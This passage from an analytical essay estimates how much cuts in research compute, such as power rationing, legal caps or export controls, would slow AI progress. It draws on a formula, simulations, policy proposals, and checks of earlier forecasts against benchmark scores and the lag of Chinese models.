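R is research effort, and k is the size of the compute cut. The cut makes research effort r times smaller and progress N times slower, so N is the reciprocal of the slowdown factor.

Now compare the two developers at the same level of capability. The one with less compute has k times less training compute but progresses only N times more slowly, so its algorithms must be k/N times as efficient. It reaches that level later and has found more improvements by then. But this also means that it is already looking for harder ones, so its research slows by more than the fall in effort alone:

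N = r × (k/N)^φ

Solving for N gives

N = (r × k^φ)^(1/(1 + φ))

If φ is zero, ideas never get harder to find and N equals r. If φ is very large, research yields almost nothing extra and progress slows by the full k. Between these extremes, N is a geometric average of r and k, with k weighted φ times as heavily as r.

The value of r depends on how strongly research effort responds to compute. For a tenfold cut, r is 2.5 using the elasticity of 0.4 from the AI Futures surveys, and 4.7 using the elasticity of 0.67 implied by developers' spending.

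| φ | N if r is 2.5 | N if r is 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| Very large | 10 | 10 |

Past growth gives a rough value for φ. If software has been improving at a steady rate, φ equals the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of software. With experiment compute tripling and labour doubling each year, and using the AI Futures elasticities, the logarithm of research effort grows by about 0.61 a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, φ is 0.61 / ln 3 = 0.55. If they improve tenfold a year, φ is 0.26. With these values of φ, an r of 2.5 gives a slowdown of 3.3 to 4.1 times, and an r of 4.7 gives 5.5 to 6.1 times.

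The higher value of r probably fits the headline estimate's conditions better, because research depends more on compute once AI systems do most of the work.

### What the simulations found

To test the formula, the developer rebuilt the AI Futures Model around the continuous training run and simulated compute cuts with many combinations of parameter values. The approximations were fairly accurate. With every parameter at its median, N stayed between 5.2 and about 6 regardless of the capability level at which compute was cut.

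Most of the width of the 3.5-to-8 interval comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving now. The formula suggests that if the same growth in research effort has produced faster progress, the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly, so φ is lower and a cut does less damage. The next most important parameter is the elasticity of software progress to experiment compute.

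When the cut came two years before the Automated Coder, the median fell to about 5. Human researchers still do much of the work at that stage, and a compute cut doesn't remove them. The formula is also less reliable this early because it assumes the elasticity stays constant across the tenfold cut.

The analysis probably somewhat underestimates how much a real cut in compute would slow progress, because it treats training as one unending run. In practice, developers sometimes have to start again from scratch, for example to adopt a new model design. With a tenth of the compute, a training run that used to take three months would take 30, far beyond the roughly nine months after which longer runs stop being worthwhile. Better algorithms could shorten the run by reducing the compute it needed.

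The analysis also assumes that compute for training, experiments and AI research agents is cut by the same proportion. This tends to overstate the slowdown, because a developer could protect whichever use contributed most to progress.

### A separate estimate and smaller cuts

Another forum user, discussing export controls on chips, estimated that a fivefold cut in compute would make algorithmic progress about 2 times slower with a fixed team of human researchers and about 3.5 times slower with fully automated research. The 3.5 matches the lower end of the interval above only by coincidence, since it is for a smaller cut and covers only algorithmic progress.

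For human researchers, the calculation uses an exponent of 0.5 for compute, so a fivefold cut slows research by a factor of 5^0.5, or 2.2. An exponent of 0.43, based on survey figures behind *AI 2027*, gives 2.0. When AI systems do the research, the cut also reduces how many can run at once, but not the speed or quality of each one's work. Having fewer parallel workers adds about 0.25 to the exponent, which makes the total slowdown 5^0.75, or 3.3. The commenter rounded this up to 3.5 because they expected experiments to matter more once research is automated. Progress that depended mainly on data from outside the company would slow less, but the commenter doubted that this would make much difference.

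These figures measure the direct loss of research speed, so they correspond to r in the formula. Extending the automated case to a tenfold cut gives an r of about 6. With φ between 0.26 and 0.55, overall progress would be about 7 times slower. The second estimate therefore gives a slightly larger slowdown than the median of the first, and is well inside its interval.

If the elasticity is constant, N is a fixed power of k, so the formula also covers cuts of other sizes. A median N of 6 for a tenfold cut implies an exponent of 0.78.

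| Cut in R&D compute | Times slower, median | Range from the 80% interval | Slowdown factor, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.7 | 1.5 to 1.9 | 0.58 |
| 3-fold | 2.4 | 1.8 to 2.7 | 0.43 |
| 5-fold | 3.5 | 2.4 to 4.3 | 0.29 |
| 10-fold | 6 | 3.5 to 8 | 0.17 |

A cut in power would usually cause a smaller cut in compute, because a developer would switch off its least efficient chips first. Suppose half its power runs chips that are 1.4 times as efficient as the rest. If rationing takes away half the power, the developer can keep the efficient chips running and retain 58% of its compute. If R&D compute fell in proportion, progress would be about 1.5 times slower than under a freeze. The developer could also move compute from customers to research. If research had used 64% of the total before the cut, giving it all the remaining compute would nearly restore its old level.

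### Legal limits on research compute

A law could prevent that kind of reallocation by limiting research compute directly. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (felipecalerof, June 2026) proposes a hard cap on the R&D compute each company may use in a year, a rising tax on use just below the cap, and a separate limit on individual training runs. The proposal doesn't include a slowdown factor, but it explains why a cap on total R&D compute might take time to work.

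R&D compute is about ten times the compute used for final training runs, according to one estimate for a single company in a single year and some financial disclosures from smaller Chinese developers. A company that lost nine tenths of its R&D compute could still complete a final training run as large as before if it stopped all experiments. Its models would keep improving for a while even though its algorithms would barely improve. For this reason, felipecalerof expects limits on R&D alone to slow progress only in the medium to long term, and adds the limit on training runs to slow it sooner.

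A cap on each company may also have less effect than the formula implies. The formula treats all improvements in algorithms as the result of the company's own research, but a capped company can still learn from published research and from its rivals.

Other proposals limit the share of compute that goes to research, which has a different effect because total compute can keep growing. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies use at most 15% of their compute for research that makes AI more capable. In their illustrative breakdown of a company's compute, such research uses 64% before the cap, and serving customers uses another 19%. They roughly estimate that applying the cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by a year.

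Going from 64% to 15% is a 4.3-fold cut. If compute then stayed frozen, progress under the formula would be about 3 times slower for as long as the cap lasted. But if the company's total compute kept tripling every year, its research would regain its old amount of compute after 16 months. The company would keep its existing models and methods, so the cap could delay it by at most 16 months compared with having no cap. The estimate of a year is consistent with this limit.

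Evidence from competition between countries also suggests that a one-off loss of compute causes a limited delay if compute keeps growing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by IFP, a think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Compute that triples every year takes two and a half years to grow 16-fold, more than twice as long as the expected lead. On the same scale, a 4.3-fold cut in compute would delay progress by about seven months.

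The actual lead is hard to use as a test. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which means training models on the outputs of stronger ones. Whatever the right figure, it measures how far a developer with less compute falls behind when both sides keep expanding. It doesn't apply to a permanent freeze at the lower level, where the delay keeps growing.

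The stricter rule in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would start once companies reached the Automated Coder. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. The team assumes that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on them directly. The effective share of compute for capabilities research would therefore fall from 64% to 10%, a cut of about five sixths.

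Such a rule would add most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. If it slows progress by a similar ratio at every level of capability, the delay is longest where progress would have been slowest anyway, before AI has greatly accelerated research. The AI Futures Project considers this a drawback because it thinks extra time would be more valuable later, when AI systems are more dangerous but could also help more with safety research.

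### Late cuts and temporary cuts

Even a severe cut in compute causes little delay if it comes just before a milestone. In a comment on the forum analysis, another user described modelling military strikes that removed 90% of the leading company's present and future compute and also damaged the AI supply chain. In the model, the strikes delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years in the United States and China, but the delay shrank to six months as the strike date approached the date when training would have finished.

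After a temporary cut ends, progress can be faster than it would have been at the same level of capability without the cut. Under the formula, a developer that has settled into a tenfold cut with N equal to 6 has algorithms 10/6, or about 1.7, times as efficient as those of a developer with equally capable models whose compute was never cut. Restoring its compute would therefore let it progress about 1.7 times as fast as that developer at first, and it would recover some, but not all, of the lost time.

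felipecalerof calls the unused improvements in algorithms and hardware an overhang. A long cap might limit the overhang's growth by reducing demand for chips and so slowing hardware progress. But if hardware kept advancing, lifting the cap could give the developer far more compute than it had before. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* applies the AI Futures Project's estimates to an agreement that pauses software progress from about 2030 while compute keeps growing. Each tenfold increase in compute would make a later intelligence explosion about five times faster. Compute would have grown about 100-fold by 2033, so if the agreement collapsed then, the explosion would be about 25 times faster than without the extra compute.

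## Checking slowdown estimates against the record

No one can yet check a slowdown factor directly, because no leading developer has hit a hard cap on compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs that this growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

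Compute has become scarcer, though. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, and the price of renting chips rose about 30% in the first months of the year. Since purchases were also rising, the higher prices suggest a limit that raises costs rather than a hard cap. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

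Forecasters have no cap to study, but they can check how earlier predictions of limits turned out, whether capability followed compute when compute growth changed for other reasons, and how developers with less compute have fared.

### A compute trend that had to break

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), predicted that growth in training compute would soon slow. Lohn and Musser started from an OpenAI estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. At Google's cloud prices, a single run on this trend would cost over $450 million at the end of 2021 and more than the gross domestic product of the United States by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, costs would reach that level only 11 months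 later. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, and "certainly well before 2026".

The prediction that the old trend would not last was correct. The trend would have reached 2 × 10^29 FLOP in early 2025, a size that Epoch's 2024 study projected for 2030. But the trend may have been too steep from the start. GPT-3 used only 3,600 petaFLOPS-days in 2020 (one petaFLOPS-day is a day's work at 10^15 operations per second), when the trend implied 20,000. Epoch estimated in 2022 that training compute had doubled every six months since deep learning began. Growth of 4.2-fold a year gives a slowdown factor of 0.59 against the CSET baseline, but is no slowdown against Epoch's six-month doubling.

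Lohn and Musser thought that communication between processors was arguably the main barrier to larger models, but it proved surmountable. When they wrote, Megatron-Turing, one of the largest models, used 4,480 chips. By September 2024, according to Epoch AI, the Colossus 1 site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months.

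On capability, Lohn and Musser expected better algorithms to make up for only part of the lost compute growth. They gave no slowdown factor, but their figures imply one. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model, fell 25-fold, while the compute of the largest runs rose 300,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supplied a fifth of the combined growth. If compute growth dropped to 0.59 of its old rate and algorithms kept their pace, progress would continue at

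0.8 × 0.59 + 0.2 = 0.67

of its old speed. METR's time horizons show no such slowdown. They grew steadily from 2019 to early 2025, through the years in which the compute trend broke, and then faster. This is a weak test, because only two of the leading models in METR's data date from before 2022. Lohn and Musser also expected researchers to turn from ever larger general models towards specialised ones, yet general-purpose language models have led most of the progress since.

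### Power after GPT-5

An informal forum post from before GPT-5's release predicted a later slowdown, caused by limits on power. It gave 33% confidence that the number of chips used in leading training runs would grow much more slowly directly after GPT-5. The post assumed that GPT-5 would need about 250,000 chips and 250 MW, more than the largest known data centre had. A model with ten times as many chips would need 2.5 GW. If a site of that size took four years to build, the number of chips could grow only 1.8-fold a year.

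After adding gains in software and hardware, the author expected effective compute to grow fourfold a year. The post compared this with 22-fold growth between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or 6.2-fold if investment grew as it had before ChatGPT, and described the slowdown as a 5.5-fold or 1.55-fold drop in the growth rate. On a logarithmic scale the slowdown is much smaller, with growth falling to 0.45 or 0.76 times the earlier rate.

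Power has been easier to get than the post assumed. Four years from GPT-5's release in August 2025 would put the first 2.5 GW site in 2029, but New Carlisle has already passed 1 GW, and Microsoft's Fairwater site should come close to 2.5 GW in 2028. Developers can also train across several sites, and the author later accepted that this probably made the claim wrong. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models have been limited since early 2025, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the largest training runs grew more slowly.

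The post also predicted that capability growth would fall back towards historical rates for some time, unless GPT-5 turned out to be useful for research. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is about 15 points a year, slightly above the trend of 14 since September 2024. The author had given the prediction about chips a one-in-three chance, so its apparent failure does not show that the forecast was badly calibrated.

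### An S-curve fitted to time horizons

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data fit a levelling-off as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and found that its turning point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. This kind of curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point. OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks before that date, had a horizon of 110 minutes, so the curve implies a ceiling of roughly four hours.

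In another fitted model, the horizon depends on the product of two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. The curves' turning points are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The model stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattens.

Neither version has held up. Press accounts of METR's November 2026 measurements put the longest horizons at about 40 hours, some ten times the first curve's ceiling. METR's old trend helps test the second version. Extended from o3 with a doubling every seven months, it gives about 8 hours in July 2026 and 13 hours in November. A curve that flattened from a similar level in July would be far below the reported figure.

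Ge and colleagues claimed that base models had levelled off because scaling them had become too expensive. They did not measure compute or spending, and spending has kept rising. GPT-4.5, the last model in Epoch's non-reasoning trend, came out three months after the supposed turning point for base models and scored 137.6 on the ECI, two points above that trend.

The method made a levelling-off easier to find. Ge and colleagues fitted the single S-curve to horizons in ordinary time units instead of logarithms, so the few most recent models dominated the result. A 10% error on a two-hour horizon is 12 minutes, while even a 100% error on GPT-2's two-second horizon is only two seconds. Ge and colleagues also compared the curves on the same data they had used to fit them. Epoch AI used a better test for a different set of curves, fitting each one to earlier models and scoring its predictions for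 the following six months. On that test, an extra parameter does not automatically improve a curve's score.

Ge and colleagues presented their curves as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, which they also considered plausible. Their plateau was conditional on no new breakthrough occurring. They did not define a breakthrough, so anyone defending the forecast could explain its failure by saying one had occurred.

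### GPT-5's smaller training run

A drop in training compute at OpenAI provides a closer test of the link between compute and capability. Epoch AI judges in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. If GPT-5 had followed the trend of earlier GPT models, its pretraining would have taken 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

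OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024. From o1 to GPT-5, the highest score rose at 11.5 points a year, a little below the trend. Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5, which came out five months before it and scored 12 points lower, exaggerates the speed of progress because o1 had already scored higher than GPT-4.5.

Epoch attributes the result to post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, let them get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch's illustration, a developer could cut pretraining from $200 million to $20 million and still spend only $2 million on post-training. Applying these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, data and time than OpenAI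 could spare under pressure from competitors.

Other developers also made better models without much larger runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, or growth of at most 1.55-fold a year. The most compute-intensive runs grew fivefold a year over that period, but they did not always produce the best models. On a logarithmic scale, 1.55-fold growth is 0.27 times as fast as fivefold growth, which is close to the effect of a freeze in power. A forecaster who measured compute only by the final runs of leading models might conclude that a severe slowdown in compute growth had not slowed AI progress.

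But total R&D compute kept growing. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so the compute used in a final training run is a poor measure of the total. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If a dollar bought 1.35 times as much computing in 2025 as in 2024, R&D compute, measured in FLOP, grew about 2.4-fold.

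The 2024 figure is uncertain. Press reports listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for the yearly amortisation of research compute, and Epoch assumed the amortisation was spread over two years. If it was spread over four, the 2024 total would be $7 billion and FLOP would have grown only 1.7-fold, though the total rose in either case.

GPT-5 is therefore compatible with the proportional model's main claim, which links capability to R&D compute. The speed of progress fits the model less well, as it did with METR's time horizons. ECI scores rise 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models, while growth in new computing capacity worldwide fell from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold. Leading developers use only part of that capacity, but faster progress alongside slower compute growth again suggests a jump in the quality of algorithms.

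Such a jump might not last. In September 2025 Epoch cited an estimate that developers could scale up post-training compute tenfold every four months, but it thought they could not sustain that pace for much more than a year. It therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. In the ECI data Epoch collected on 1 September 2026, no model released after Claude Fable 5 had beaten its score, and by mid-August the record was two points below the trend. This was within Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model, so it is not yet evidence of a slowdown.

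### Developers with less compute

American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, so their experience could show how a chip shortage affects AI progress. The table uses Epoch's ECI scores to measure how far some of the best Chinese models trailed, first behind the earliest leading model with at least the same score and then behind Epoch's trend line for reasoning models.

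| Chinese model | ECI score | Months behind the first model to match it | Months behind the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 Thinking, July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 150.9 | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
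| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The two columns can differ by almost three months because records rise in steps. For example, the first model to match GLM-5.1 was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored two points higher. Similarly, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed closed models by about four months since January 2026, with an average gap of 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months of progress. The scores are also uncertain. The 90% interval for Kimi K3 extends about 2.5 points, or two months of progress, on either side.

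A developer with less compute can stay a constant time behind the leaders while progressing as fast as they do, so a steady lag is not a slowdown. If its capability grows at s times their speed, its lag increases by 1 − s years every year. At half their speed (s = 0.5), it would fall another six months behind each year.

In the 18 months between DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, the Chinese lag behind the trend line grew by about three months, which implies an s of 0.84. But the lag shrank between November 2025 and July 2026, which implies an s above one. Starting earlier also reverses the result, since from September 2024 to July 2026 the best Chinese score rose by 28 points and the best score overall by 26. These data rule out a collapse in Chinese progress, but they are consistent with either a mild slowdown or none.

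Even a precise value of s would be hard to apply to a shortage that affected everyone, because followers benefit from leading companies' compute as well as their own. They can use methods that the leaders have already tested, and can train on the outputs of stronger models. If the leaders were short of power too, followers would have fewer new discoveries to copy.

Companies that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments and should put more of their R&D compute into final training runs. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax fit the pattern but Z.ai did not, and Epoch considered the evidence inconclusive.

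It is also unclear how much compute Chinese developers have. Smuggled chips would not appear in official figures, and companies can rent chips in other countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cautions that a system's location does not necessarily show who uses it. If Chinese developers have more compute than outsiders think, observers who judge export controls by these developers' progress will underestimate how much full enforcement would slow them.

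The measured lag also depends on the benchmark. Followers may do best on widely used tests that they can prepare for. On cyber capabilities, open-weight models trail by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Anthropic may be a better case, because it had less compute than OpenAI but was already among the leading developers. Its cloud computing bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind in compute in 2025. Since then, Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so Anthropic's has grown 1.26 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic's best ECI score rose by about 16 points a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's best score rose by about 14 points a year from o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, so Anthropic's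 rose 1.14 times as fast.

The direction fits the proportional model, and the smaller ratio for capability would fit a version in which some progress doesn't depend on a company's own compute. But the comparison covers two companies over slightly different periods. Their spending also includes compute for serving customers, and Anthropic's revenue was growing unusually fast, so its R&D compute may have grown more slowly than its total compute.

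### What to record in advance

These cases suggest that before a limit binds, forecasters should record more than the measure of capability, the baseline and the binding date. They should also record the benchmark version, the period used to estimate the baseline, and an observable sign that the cap is hard, such as developers being unable to get more power at any price they are willing to pay. They should predict growth in R&D compute, in FLOP, separately from growth in capability. If growth in R&D compute doesn't slow, the forecast about inputs has failed and the slowdown factor remains untested.

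The forecaster should also say how to treat new methods. They can count every improvement in algorithms as part of the result, or they can exclude breakthroughs. If they exclude breakthroughs, they must define them beforehand, for instance as any method that cuts the compute needed for a given score tenfold within a year.

The scoring date matters because mild slowdowns take a long time to detect. Epoch's ECI trend reaches 170 at the start of January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. Suppose capability is on the trend at that point, progress then slows, and the interval keeps widening at its recent pace. The table shows when the slowed path would fall below the interval.

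| Slowdown factor from January 2027 | ECI points gained per year | Time until scores fall below the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5 months |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 8 months |
| 0.7 | 9.9 | 15 months |
| 0.8 | 11.3 | 28 months |

Finding out why progress slowed would take longer. Suppose a power freeze cuts compute growth from threefold to 1.4-fold a year, and the ECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. In the first year, the ECI would gain about 9.0 points if algorithms kept improving at their old pace, and 7.4 under the proportional model, in which algorithmic progress slows gradually. That 1.6-point difference is smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score, which is about 3 points either way for the best models. The difference would grow to 4.8 points after two years and 8.6 after three. A forecaster who wants to know whether algorithmic progress depends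 on compute should therefore set the scoring date at least two years after the freeze, unless developers run the controlled trials that Ho and Whitfill propose.

OpenAI's plans could provide an earlier but much weaker test. The company expects its data-centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch uses 12 GW at the end of that year as an example, which would mean capacity grew 2.5-fold a year from 2025, down from threefold a year over the previous two years. If chip efficiency kept improving at the same rate, compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year instead of fourfold, and the proportional model would predict progress at 0.87 times its earlier speed. At that speed, the ECI would take more than five years to fall below the interval.
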